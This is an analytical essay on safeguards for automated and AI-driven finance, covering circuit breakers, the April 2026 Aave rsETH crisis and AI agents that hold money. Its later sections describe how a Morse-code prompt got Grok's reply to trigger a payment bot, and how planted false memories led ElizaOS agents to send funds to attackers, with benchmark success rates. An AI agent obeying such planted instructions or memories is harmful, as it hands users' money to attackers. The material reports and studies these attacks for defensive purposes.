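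A market-wide halt would have been no use against Knight, which was buying some shares and selling others. Price bands for single shares are better suited to that kind of failure. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* describes a simpler version that regulators introduced in 2010, which paused trading in a share when its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. The bands that replaced it in 2013 block trades outside a moving price range and pause trading in the share only if the buying or selling pressure lasts.

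Brokers apply the third kind of control. The SEC's market access rule requires them to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with mistaken prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. Many brokers and exchanges also have kill switches, which cancel a firm's open orders and refuse new ones. A kill switch cannot undo trades, so if Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have had to sell everything the router had bought by then.

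These limits also have gaps. Knight had been subject to the market access rule for about a year when its router failed, and its chief executive had signed the required annual certificate that March. CFTC testimony from May 2010 shows that the big futures exchanges already rejected oversized orders and orders priced far from the market. Those checks did not prevent the flash crash, presumably because each of the fund's orders looked ordinary on its own.

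### One share hits its band

If a large company's share has traded at an average of $40 over the past five minutes, that average is its reference price. For most large US shares, the price band extends 5% above and below the reference price, so this share can trade between $38 and $42.

Suppose a broker's program malfunctions and starts selling a share, using up the bids from $39.90 down to $38, the lower limit of the share's price band. No exchange may carry out a trade below that limit. Once the lowest offer is $38, the share enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds, during which traders can still buy at $38. If buyers take all the shares offered at that price within that time, or the sellers cancel, normal trading resumes. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for at least five minutes and reopens it with an auction. If the auction price is $37, the new band runs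 from $35.15 to $38.85.

The 15-second limit state is meant to distinguish a brief shortage of buyers from a real problem. According to FOW's report on the proposal, this design was chosen because a limit state, unlike a fixed pause, ends by itself when someone is willing to trade.

Because the reference price follows the market, however, the band limits how fast a share's price can move but not how far. If a share falls steadily by 1% a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5% above the current price. Even with a short delay in updating the reference price, the share stays inside its 5% band, and after half an hour it has lost 26% without a trading pause. A faulty program that sells slowly could therefore do a lot of damage without triggering the control, which is one reason limits at the firm still matter.

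### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide breaker at the start of 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland shares, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon, which halted trading for 15 minutes. About six minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the index fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening, then reached 7% within about two minutes of the restart. The market traded for less than 15 minutes in total that day. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

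Investors already had reasons to sell, because the currency was weakening and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The circuit breaker's design gave them another. After the first halt, everyone knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had to do it at once. Chinese officials themselves said that the mechanism had pulled the market towards its thresholds.

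The first two thresholds in the US system are six percentage points apart. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but the S&P 500 did not fall 13% on any of those days, though it closed 12% down on 16 March. Four halts are a small sample, and the US Federal Reserve was intervening heavily that month, but the comparison suggests that the narrow gap between China's thresholds caused much of its trouble.

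### The halts of 24 August 2015

The price bands for single shares had their first big test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in Chinese shares. The S&P 500 lost a little over 5% at its worst, too little to trigger a market-wide halt, but trading paused 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to the SEC staff paper *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

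The disruption was worst in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, traders buy the fund and sell the shares, which brings the two prices back together. That morning many shares had not opened or had just been paused, so traders could not be sure what a basket was worth. They also risked buying a fund that would be paused before they could sell it. One fund that tracks the S&P 500 traded about 26% below its previous close while the index was down by around 5%.

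The price bands could then hinder the recovery. If a fund worth $38 reopens at $30 because few buyers joined the auction, its new band ends at $31.50. Buyers willing to pay $36 can't trade at that price, and their orders may trigger another pause as the price rises. Tests of the band on a single share would not have revealed this problem. Exchanges later changed how shares reopen after a pause.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

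As prices approach the threshold for a trading halt, people who fear being locked in will, in theory, sell early and make the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how a circuit breaker can affect trading before a halt. The model has two groups of perfectly rational investors, and the more optimistic group borrows money to buy shares. Nobody can safely hold borrowed positions through a halt, because they can't sell if bad news arrives. The optimists therefore have to cut their debts before the market closes, and the price at that point depends on what the pessimists will pay. In the model, a breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and raises the chance of reaching it, even without panic.

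Evidence from real markets is mixed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) examines minute-by-minute trading in Taiwan, where shares could move no more than 7% a day. Prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they did so near the lower limit, which is the one that matters in a crash. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) examines the Spanish exchange, where a share that hits its limit goes into a short auction, and does not find the rush towards the limit that the theory predicts.

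The difference between Taiwan and Spain makes sense if traders fear being unable to get out, because a five-minute auction is a much smaller threat than a limit that holds until the next day. If so, a short pause with a clear way back into the market is fairly safe, and China's rule was about as bad as it could be. This explanation rests on a handful of markets with different traders and rules, so I would not put much weight on it for a market full of AI agents. A program that learns from experience might well learn where the threshold is and sell before the price reaches it.

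### Should there be a halt for faulty AI?

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, worried that AI agents might respond alike to the same triggers and so amplify a market fall (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She said simulations could explore, among other things, whether markets need guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". The Bank is running some simulations with other central banks under the name Project Logos.

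She asked this as a question, and the Bank had proposed no rule. Headlines such as Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* are accurate if "explores" is read literally. According to the same article, a committee of MPs had accused the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in January of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI.

Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic". Knight's failure supports her view, because the router traded for 45 minutes even though people were watching and had the position on their screen. People are still needed to set the limits beforehand and decide when to start again.

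Existing circuit breakers are triggered by prices, so a 7% fall stops the market whether people, conventional programs or language models are selling. This is an advantage because prices are quick to measure and nobody has to identify the culprit before trading stops. A switch for faulty AI models would require someone to establish that a model was at fault, and in 45 minutes Knight could not establish that its own router was. The authorities would also have to know which firms used the model. If the switch stopped all trading anyway, an AI-specific trigger would seem to add little, except perhaps an earlier halt when supervisors already know that a widely used model is defective.

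Jón Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, had raised an objection before Breeden's speech. His slides for a banking conference, *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025), contrast suspending trading with turning off AI. He argues that turning off AI may not be possible because firms come to depend on their AI systems to function, so a shutdown could cause more disruption than the fault. The systems also interact across many institutions, and they might anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it.

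The first of these points seems right to me, and the flash crash is decent evidence for it. Firms that fell back on manual trading in 2010 could cover only part of the market. A bank that uses AI to price its trades and hedge its risks would be in a worse position, especially if, as Danielsson fears, automation has left fewer junior staff learning that work. But this is mainly an argument against switching off models. Breeden's question was about limiting or stopping trading, which leaves the software running. A trading halt can still hurt firms that owe payments and cannot sell anything to raise the cash, but this is true of any halt. The slides give no example of a system that anticipates a shutdown, and human traders in China anticipated one without AI.

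Danielsson suggests other measures. Central banks could commit in advance to step in automatically if prices fall by a set amount, so that private AI systems would gain nothing from strategies that pay off only in a deeper crash. He accepts that firms could exploit such a commitment if it were badly designed. Firms could also be asked to report which models they use, where and for what, along with signs that many firms depend on the same supplier. An AI-specific halt would need this information, so it is worth collecting whichever side is right.

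The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, returned to the subject in an article on 30 September. The headline of Popowicz (2026), *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, is more definite than Bailey's words as quoted in The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. He writes that regulation is the wrong place to start and that "understanding, testing and establishing credible points of intervention must come first". A point of intervention could be a kill switch, a limit on orders or a supervisor's right to suspend a model. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee looked again in November at what happens when many AI agents react to similar information or interact across institutions.

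Breeden's own remarks in October were about cyberattacks. She called AI a "systemic risk" and wanted banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, meaning backup systems entirely separate from their main technology (Cyprus Mail, *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches*, 2026). Such backups would also partly answer Danielsson. A bank can switch off a faulty model without losing essential services if a backup can keep them running and does not use the same model.

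## The run on Aave in April 2026 and the emergency powers used

In April 2026, thieves deceived the system that guarded another project's tokens and used those tokens to borrow from Aave, and depositors then rushed to withdraw their funds. AI did not cause the crisis. Chaos Labs' risk agents were already inactive, and people were setting Aave's limits by hand. Galaxy Research (2026), part of a crypto investment firm, suspects that better AI tools are speeding up attacks on such markets, but it gives no evidence that these thieves used any. The crisis is still relevant because it tested the emergency controls that an AI-managed market would rely on.

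### Borrowing against stolen tokens

The stolen token was rsETH, which Kelp DAO issues to people who stake ether through it. It circulates on about 20 blockchains, connected by a bridge. When someone moves rsETH from Ethereum to another blockchain, the bridge locks the original on Ethereum and issues a copy on the other chain. The owner destroys the copy to get the original back, so there should always be at least as many locked originals as copies.

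Kelp's bridge relied on a single outside verifier to confirm that an owner had destroyed a copy. At 17:35 UTC on 18 April, attackers tricked that verifier into confirming a transfer that had never happened, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), this left only 223 rsETH backing all the copies. LayerZero, the company that ran the verifier, has tentatively blamed North Korea's Lazarus Group.

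Selling that much rsETH would have crashed its price, so the attackers used most of it as collateral. They deposited 89,567 rsETH on Aave and borrowed 82,650 ether and a little wstETH, about $193 million in all, which they never repaid. Aave let them borrow up to 93% of the collateral's value, while Fluid, a competitor, allowed about 75%.

None of Aave's automatic controls stopped them. Its oracle valued rsETH at the rate at which Kelp exchanges it for ether. That rate had not changed, so the loans looked sound. A circuit breaker that watches prices, like those on stock exchanges, would have missed the theft for the same reason. Aave also caps how much of each token it accepts, but *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026), by the blockchain security company BlockSec, notes that Aave had raised the cap on its main Ethereum market to 530,000 rsETH nine days earlier. That was about 84% of all the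 rsETH in existence before the theft.

Kelp halted its contracts at 18:21, which blocked the theft of another 40,000 rsETH. Aave's guardian, a group of nine keyholders, five of whom must sign, began freezing rsETH at 18:52, 77 minutes after the theft, according to Aave's *rsETH incident — 2026-04-18* (2026). The freeze stopped more rsETH from entering Aave. It came too late to prevent the loans, which the attackers had taken out before Kelp's halt, according to *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* (2026), a study by the blockchain data company Glassnode.

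### Why depositors could not leave

Suppose ten people each deposit 10 ether in a pool, and borrowers take 80 of the 100 ether. If two depositors withdraw their 10 ether each, the pool is empty. The other eight are still owed 80 ether, but all of it is out on loan, so they can't withdraw until a borrower repays or someone makes a new deposit.

Suppose that 10 of the 80 ether went to a thief who will never repay. Shared among ten depositors, the loss is 10% each. If two of them withdraw in full, taking 20 ether between them, the remaining eight share the same loss, at 12.5% each. Each full withdrawal increases the loss for those who stay, so even a depositor who thinks the loss is small has a reason to leave before the others.

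On Aave's main Ethereum market, lendable ether fell from $689 million at 17:00 to $1.5 million at 19:00, according to Glassnode. The attackers' loans on that market totalled about $122 million, so other users took out most of the money.

The run then spread to pools that had nothing to do with rsETH. Depositors who could not withdraw their ether borrowed about $300 million of stablecoins against it and left with those instead. By 02:00 on 19 April, less than 1% of the lendable USDT, the largest stablecoin, remained on the main market. Its main rival, USDC, reached the same point three hours later.

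Galaxy Research estimates that Aave's total deposits fell by about $8.45 billion in two days, from $26.4 billion to $17.9 billion. Bloomberg Law's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* (2026) gives a rounded figure of $10 billion over a longer period. These totals are in dollars, so they change with the price of ether as well as with deposits and withdrawals.

### The freeze on ether

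The guardian froze ether itself on six Aave markets at 02:28 UTC on 19 April. Glassnode gives this date, while Aave's incident report, Galaxy Research and BlockSec give 20 April. Aave's forum shows that 19 April is right, because the freeze announcement is the third post in its thread and the 26th post, by a user called Pablo (2026), is dated 19 April, 11:35 a.m. The guardian therefore acted about seven and a half hours after the pool emptied, not the 31 hours that the later date implies.

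A freeze on Aave blocks new deposits and new loans of a token but still allows repayments and withdrawals. This freeze also stopped people from using ether as collateral for new loans. Suppose a borrower in the small pool repays 5 ether. Without a freeze, someone with bad collateral could borrow it at once. The freeze makes the pool safer by keeping the 5 ether there until a depositor withdraws it.

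But the freeze also stops a newcomer from depositing 10 ether to earn the high interest, which would have let one of the eight leave. The eight can also no longer borrow stablecoins against their trapped ether. They can only wait for borrowers to repay or sell their claims to someone else. Galaxy Research put the discount on such claims at 1–2%, but one user in the Aave thread could only sell claims on two smaller blockchains at a loss of more than 50%.

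BlockSec's claim that the freeze was the only way to cap the damage is weak. BlockSec says others could have deposited rsETH and taken out ether, but the guardian had already prevented this by freezing rsETH the evening before. Aave had a better reason, which was to stop the trouble spreading to stablecoins. But the USDT pool on the main market was almost empty by then, so any benefit was probably greater on other blockchains. On 21 April Aave allowed new ether deposits on the main market again, to bring in fresh money.

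Aave's risk managers also cut the interest rate on borrowed ether. On four smaller markets, the rate for a fully lent pool fell to 3%, from between 8.5% and 10.5%. The cut was meant to keep leveraged borrowers solvent, but a forum user objected that it would make ether even harder to withdraw. Galaxy Research describes the same trade-off. In February, LlamaRisk had criticised Chaos Labs' agent for lowering rates under stress, but in April LlamaRisk helped make a similar cut by hand. The situations differed because the pool was frozen in April, so high rates could not attract new deposits, though they could still have encouraged repayments.

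The empty pools weakened liquidation too. A liquidator who seized ether collateral would have received only a claim on an empty pool, so liquidators had little reason to take on the risk. Aave estimated that a 30% fall in the price of ether would push about $217 million of debt on Ethereum into liquidation.

### The bad debt and the rescue

Aave's estimate of the bad debt depended on how Kelp shared out the loss. If every rsETH lost about 15% of its value, Aave would be left with $123.7 million of bad debt. If only the copies on other blockchains lost value, they would lose about 74%, and the bad debt would be $230.1 million.

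The second figure is higher because each borrower absorbs the first part of a loss. If a borrower owes $93 against $100 of rsETH, a 15% loss leaves $85 of collateral, $8 short of the debt. A 74% loss leaves $26, $67 short. If the whole loss falls on the copies, the $7 of extra collateral behind each such loan on Ethereum absorbs none of it.

Neither outcome took effect, because a coalition called DeFi United restored the missing backing of about 163,000 ether. Goverland, a site for token-holder votes, estimated that recovered or recoverable assets could cover 54% of the gap, leaving donors to find about 75,000 ether. Miller (2026), in *Aave's 25,000 ETH Contribution to Restore Kelp DAO's rsETH Backing*, reports that Aave's contractors proposed giving 25,000 ether on behalf of the DAO. Commitments eventually passed $300 million, according to a news summary that the exchange MEXC republished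 as *Aave’s April 2026 rsETH Incident Post Mortem* (2026).

Aave's token holders voted to set a temporary false price for rsETH in order to seize the attackers' collateral, as The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* explains. The false price made the attackers' loans eligible for liquidation. Aave set this price deliberately, unlike the wrong price that had caused honest borrowers to lose their collateral in March. It liquidated the attackers' loans on 6 May and reported that this did not affect other users.

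Kelp replaced the last of the missing rsETH on 25 May, 37 days after the theft, and Aave confirmed that its markets were working normally, according to CryptoNinjas' *Kelp DAO Restores 116K rsETH as Aave Confirms Full Recovery* (2026). The final loss therefore fell mainly on the donors, though most published figures are pledges and don't show who actually paid what. Some depositors had still waited for weeks, and anyone who had sold a claim at half price did not benefit from the rescue. As of 22 April, BlockSec counted about 31% of the attackers' proceeds as frozen or intercepted.

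Aave has since become more cautious about such collateral. Basis Desk's *Aave V3 Core Proposes Freezing $1.33B in Long-Tail Collateral* (2026), an AI-written news article, reports that LlamaRisk proposed in November to freeze rsETH and several similar tokens on the main market, and that these tokens together made up $1.33 billion of collateral.

### Who could stop what

The most far-reaching intervention was on Arbitrum, a blockchain built on Ethereum, where the attackers held some of the borrowed ether. Arbitrum's Security Council has 12 members, and any nine of them can change its core contracts without delay. At 03:35 UTC on 21 April, the council moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of the attackers' account without their key. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council temporarily changed the bridge contract to issue a transfer in the attackers'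 name. The ether went to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release it.

| Power | Who holds it | Speed in April | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits | Code, with limits that people set beforehand | Instant, but too loose to block the deposits | Recognise that a token had lost its backing |
| Aave's guardian | 5 of 9 keyholders | 77 minutes for rsETH, about 9 hours for ether | Recover loans or refill a pool |
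| Token-holder votes | Holders of Aave's voting token | 10 days until the vote on rescue money opened | Act during the run |
| Arbitrum's Security Council | 9 of 12 members | 58 hours | Reach the attackers' ether on Ethereum |

Even the ten days were quick for a vote. Aave's *rsETH Incident Funding Update* (2026) shows that the organisers skipped ahead of the normal timetable. The guardian has done better against slower problems. It froze rsETH in April 2025 after a bug had created too many tokens, and Aave's *rsETH precautionary freezing 30/04/2025* (2025) records no harm to the protocol. The attackers in 2026 had prepared in advance and needed less than an hour.

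Several forum users proposed a limit on how much anyone can borrow in a given period. If Aave had capped new loans against rsETH at $10 million an hour, the attackers could have borrowed about $13 million in the 77 minutes before the freeze. The cap would have to cover all borrowers together, because the attackers spread their loans over seven addresses. Honest large borrowers would therefore sometimes have to wait.

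Another user wanted autonomous agents to freeze markets when they detect an attack. An agent could act faster than five people, but it would have to tell a thief from a large customer, and a mistaken freeze would trap everyone's funds in the pool. A borrowing limit is the better first step because it works without identifying the thief.

Separate pools can also contain a loss without anyone having to act. Morpho, a rival lending protocol, had only about $1 million of exposure to rsETH, in two isolated markets, partly because of its design and partly because it had much less rsETH to begin with. One forum user pointed out that a Morpho market in rsETH had run out of ether as well. Separate pools did not stop the fear from spreading, and depositors withdrew money from Morpho too.

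### Do these powers contradict decentralisation?

BlockSec argues that Arbitrum users believe nobody can move their assets without their key, and that the council has shown they are wrong. The same method would work on any account, and only the council's norms limit its use.

Supporters on Arbitrum's forum replied that the council had always been a public part of the system and that the ether would have been gone before a full vote could finish. One of them praised it for acting within a narrow scope, although its powers extend beyond what it did on 21 April. Most of the critics on the forum also approved of the seizure, but they wanted published rules on when the council may act and how it must report afterwards. Galaxy Research also cares less about whether such powers exist than about whether they are "bounded, governed, and predictable".

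A market with a guardian can still be decentralised in the sense that no single company executes or settles its trades. But a security council contradicts the stronger promise that nobody can interfere with a user's money. This objection applies more strongly to Arbitrum's council than to Aave's guardian, which can stop activity in a market but cannot take anyone's assets.

The power to seize money also attracts people who want it used for their benefit. On 1 May, plaintiffs with court judgments related to North Korea served a restraining notice on Arbitrum's DAO to block the release of the ether. They had someone to serve only because the DAO could move the attackers' coins. A judge later let the DAO transfer the ether to Aave's company with the restraint still attached, according to CryptoNinjas' *Aave Unveils $71M rsETH Recovery Push* (2026).

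A dispute over Umbrella, Aave's fund for covering bad debt, raised the same problem on a smaller scale. Users who deposit ether in the fund earn interest and accept that Aave may use their money to cover losses. They can withdraw after giving 20 days' notice. By 20 April, depositors had given notice on about 80% of the ether in the fund, so Aave's incident report recommended pausing withdrawals. Members objected that the published terms promised automatic rules and did not let anyone lock depositors in afterwards. In the end, Aave did not use the fund to cover losses, according to the Turkish news site COINTURK (2026).

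### An agent that holds its own keys

Whoever has a blockchain account's private key, a secret number used to sign transactions, controls the account. The ledger does not check whether the signer is a person or a program, so a company that gives an AI agent its own key gives it an account that no bank can close. The April attackers had about 75,700 ether on Ethereum in plain view, but none of the emergency powers could stop them from moving it.

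Suppose that a trading agent with its own key starts making ruinous trades. Its owner can stop it by switching off the computer, unless a copy of the agent and its key is running on another machine. Aave's guardian can freeze a token, but that stops every user of the token, and the agent can move to another protocol. A token-holder vote takes days. A blockchain's security council could seize the agent's money on that blockchain, but not on others. Galaxy Research notes that Circle can block an address, as can some other stablecoin issuers, but ether has no issuer to do this.

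Switching off the agent can also do damage. If it has a loan close to liquidation, nobody else can add collateral from its account. If the owner wipes the machine that held the only copy of the key, the money is lost for good.

No such agent took part in the April crisis. The crisis shows that a keyholder can stay out of reach, but it is not evidence that an AI agent would copy itself or resist a shutdown.

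The best protection is never to give the agent the main key. The owner can keep the money in a smart contract and give the agent a second key with limited rights, such as permission to spend $1,000 a day on approved protocols for seven days. The permission expires unless the owner renews it, so the agent can lose at most $7,000 even if nobody notices a fault. The contract enforces this limit wherever the agent is running.

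Larger payments could wait for a fixed time, during which the owner or a guardian could cancel them. In April, a one-hour delay would have ended before Aave's guardian acted. A one-day delay would have been long enough for the guardian, but not for Arbitrum's council.

These limits protect only the money in that contract. Anyone can create a new blockchain account for free, so an agent that receives money from somewhere else could keep it under a key its owner has never seen. The agent would still need companies for some services, such as renting computers or exchanging crypto for money in a bank. Those companies could refuse it, but only if they knew their customer was the agent.

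## AI agents that hold money and can be tricked into sending it

An AI system can lose money without holding a private key if another program treats its text as an order to pay. On 4 May 2026, a stranger used a post on X to get 3 billion tokens out of a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. This incident is direct evidence about language models, which were not involved in the failures on Aave and the stock exchanges.

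### The wallet linked to Grok

Bankr lets people move and trade crypto by writing to a bot, Bankrbot, in plain English. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI administered this wallet and that whoever controls the X account controls the money, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The wallet held a large amount of DRB, a little-known token on the Base blockchain.

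CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from posts on X, although the original message is no longer online. The wallet first received a Bankr membership token, which reportedly unlocked more transfer functions. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent it as a gift. The attacker then got Grok to translate a Morse code message. Grok's public reply contained the decoded text, an instruction to Bankrbot to send tokens from the wallet to the attacker. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

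Estimates of the loss run from about $150,000 in BeInCrypto's headline to about $200,000 in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. The recipient soon sold the tokens. 0xDeployer said that 80% of the money had been returned, and some reports described the rest as an informal reward for finding a flaw. A group named the DRB Task Force called it theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. If so, the recovery depended more on identifying him than on any safeguard.

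An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok, to stop one language model from passing planted instructions to another. 0xDeployer said that a rewrite of the agent left out this block. Knight Capital made a similar mistake in 2005, when it moved a safety check and did not retest the old code. Bankr has since added a stricter block on Grok's account, which fixes this case but does not protect the agent from other chatbots that repeat what strangers ask them to say.

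### How a translation became a payment order

Translating Morse code is ordinary work for a chatbot. A more careful model might have noticed that the decoded text was an order to a payment bot, but the loss happened because Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as an instruction from the account's owner. Bankrbot had correctly identified the account that posted the reply, but the reply did not express the owner's wishes. A bank would make the same mistake if it obeyed any instruction read out over a company's phone line, and the company's receptionist read out whatever visitors handed her.

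Computer scientists call a program in Bankrbot's position a confused deputy. It has a legitimate power, and someone who lacks that power gets the program to use it for him. Bankr said that it did not hold the keys, while BeInCrypto reports that Bankr signed and sent the transfer. Who held them makes little difference, because Bankr's software could spend the money and text from strangers could reach that software through Grok.

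The survey *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for language-model agents that hold assets or payment credentials and need no human approval for each payment. Grok alone did not fit this definition, but the combination of Grok, Bankrbot and the wallet did. Tested separately, Grok would have produced a correct translation and Bankrbot would have carried out an instruction from the right account. Only a test of the whole path from a public post to a payment would have revealed the danger.

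### A loss without an attacker

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave tokens worth perhaps $450,000 to a man who had asked for about $320. Its operator, Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explains what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He had given the agent an X account, access to trading protocols and a wallet with $50,000, a setup ForkLog dates to 20 February. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and sending it to people who begged for money in replies to its posts.

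Then the agent's session crashed, because the name of a tool call was longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed. Pash had to start a new session, which wiped the agent's working memory, and he told it to catch up by reading its old conversations. From those it recovered its habit of giving tokens away, but not the fact that it already owned 52 million of them. When the next beggar appeared, it bought about $300 worth and checked its balance only afterwards. The calculation it needed was simple:

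tokens bought = balance after the purchase − balance before the purchase

The agent didn't know its balance before the purchase and in effect treated it as zero. It therefore assumed that it had just bought all 52 million tokens it held, and sent them.

Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* values the transfer at roughly $250,000 and reports that the recipient could sell the tokens for only about $40,000 because there were so few buyers. It also gives a different cause, that the agent tried to send 52,439 tokens and sent a thousand times as many. Pash's explanation, though it is one man's account of his own agent, fits better because the agent sent its entire holding, which a misplaced decimal point would match only by coincidence.

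### Planting false memories

An attacker who can write to an agent's memory can cause errors like this on purpose. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested this on ElizaOS, a framework for building crypto agents. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million at the time. The researchers began with an ordinary prompt injection. They posted a reply on X asking the agent to send a little ether, and it sent real money. They then marked text from X as data and told the model not to follow instructions in it, which stopped the prompt injection.

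It did not stop false memories. ElizaOS kept conversations from all users and platforms in one shared memory. On the chat service Discord, the researchers sent the agent a message that contained an invented record of past exchanges and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. Later, when a user on X asked it to transfer ether on a test network, it sent the ether to the attacker's address. The user's request was genuine, so a filter that checked only for suspicious requests would not have flagged it.

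The team built a benchmark with 135 multi-step tasks, such as trading tokens or voting in a DAO, and 564 attacks. Each attack appeared either in data the agent retrieved during the task (prompt injection) or in its supposed record of earlier work (false memory). The team also tested three versions of the agent's standing instructions: one with no special warnings, one that told the model to beware of risky content, and one that told it to ask the user before any transaction. The table shows the results for two of the four models on the 78 trading tasks.

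| Model and instructions | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful prompt injections | Successful false memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no warning | 68 of 78 | 75.1% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o, security warning | 71 of 78 | 21.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o, ask first | 11 of 78 | 4.1% | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, no warning | 74 of 78 | 0.8% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, security warning | 73 of 78 | 0.3% | 56.9% |
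| Claude Sonnet 3.7, ask first | 61 of 78 | 0.2% | 35.9% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted almost every prompt injection but followed most of the false memories. Training a model to resist malicious web pages apparently does not protect it from text that looks like a record of its own past. The "ask first" rows overstate the protection from that instruction, at least for GPT-4o. Under it, GPT-4o completed only 11 of the 78 ordinary tasks, probably because the test had no user to answer its questions. Many attacks may therefore have failed only because the agent did nothing.

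Extra training worked much better than warnings. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on about 2,200 blockchain requests with planted false memories and 3,000 ordinary ones. Attacks using false memories then succeeded 1.7% of the time, down from 85.1%, and the model still completed 87.1% of ordinary tasks. The test used only single-step tasks and the same general kind of attack the model had trained on, so it gives little evidence of how the model would handle an attacker who knows about the training and looks for a way around it.

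The benchmark also starts with the false memory already in place. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier memory attacks by other groups for assuming that the attacker can reach the memory store or the agent directly, which would normally take the user's credentials. This objection is a good one for a private assistant but weaker for a public bot like the one on Discord, which anyone can talk to.

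### Are newer models harder to fool?

Some models are much harder to trick than others. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents on finance tasks with attacks hidden in their surroundings and tools. In OpenClaw, the framework that Lobstar Wilde used, the attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 34.9% against GPT-5.4 and 26.2% against the older GPT-5.2. These figures suggest that a buyer cannot count on a more capable model to resist attacks better, although Patlan and colleagues had found that more capable models did.

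Memory remains a weak point. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks. In one example from *Bad Memory* (2026), researchers planted a rule in an agent's files telling it to always recommend one brand of credit card. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the rule as a probable injection and refused to follow it, but left it for the user to delete. That is defensible, since an agent should not edit its owner's files at will, but it leaves the rule in place for the next session, which may run on a less careful model.

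An attacker can also feed a trading agent false information instead of instructions. The attacks tested in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) included an invented report that a chief executive had been arrested. The five strongest succeeded 45.0% of the time against GPT-5 and 44.0% against the older GPT-4o. False facts worked much less often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o (43% vs. 93%), but false signals in structured data worked much more often (60% vs. 0%). The comparison covers only five shares with three repeats each, so the detailed results may not replicate.

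The newest model in these tests is Claude Opus 5.5, which ran a crypto wallet in *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026). Six of its ten tasks contained a planted trap. It avoided five, including a false invoice and a request to hand over ownership of a contract. In the sixth, it proposed depositing money into a fake bridge described in documentation, a mistake that can empty a wallet. Ten tasks is a very small sample, and the researchers had told the model it was on a test network, which may have made it more careful than usual.

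### AI that finds flaws in protocols

An agent can do exactly what its owner wants and still lose the money if the protocol it pays into has a flaw. Language models have become useful for finding such flaws. EVMbench, a benchmark of 120 known vulnerabilities from 40 code collections, tests whether agents can detect the flaw, repair the code or carry out an attack on a private copy of Ethereum. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators concluded that the main difficulty was finding the flaw, more than repairing it or building the attack.

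Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, used 541 real attacks on blockchain programs and got a different ranking. The best scores were 37.5% for detection, 43.7% for exploitation and 23.4% for repair. The top agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, made $57.4 million in simulated profit over 200 cases at a cost of $2.39 each, or less than $500 in total. Nobody could earn that today, because attackers had already used these flaws. The models may also have read about some of them in training. But at that price, an attacker could afford to try thousands of contracts.

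Defenders can use the same agents to search their own code, attack a private copy and test a repair. They have the advantage before release, when nobody else has seen the code. After release the advantage shifts to attackers, because a defender has to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one and loses almost nothing when an attempt on a private copy fails. A bad repair can also leave the flaw open or block honest users. The benchmark checks repairs for both problems, which may be why the scores are so low. Some contracts cannot be repaired because their code is permanent, and Huang and colleagues tested repairs only on contracts that allow upgrades.

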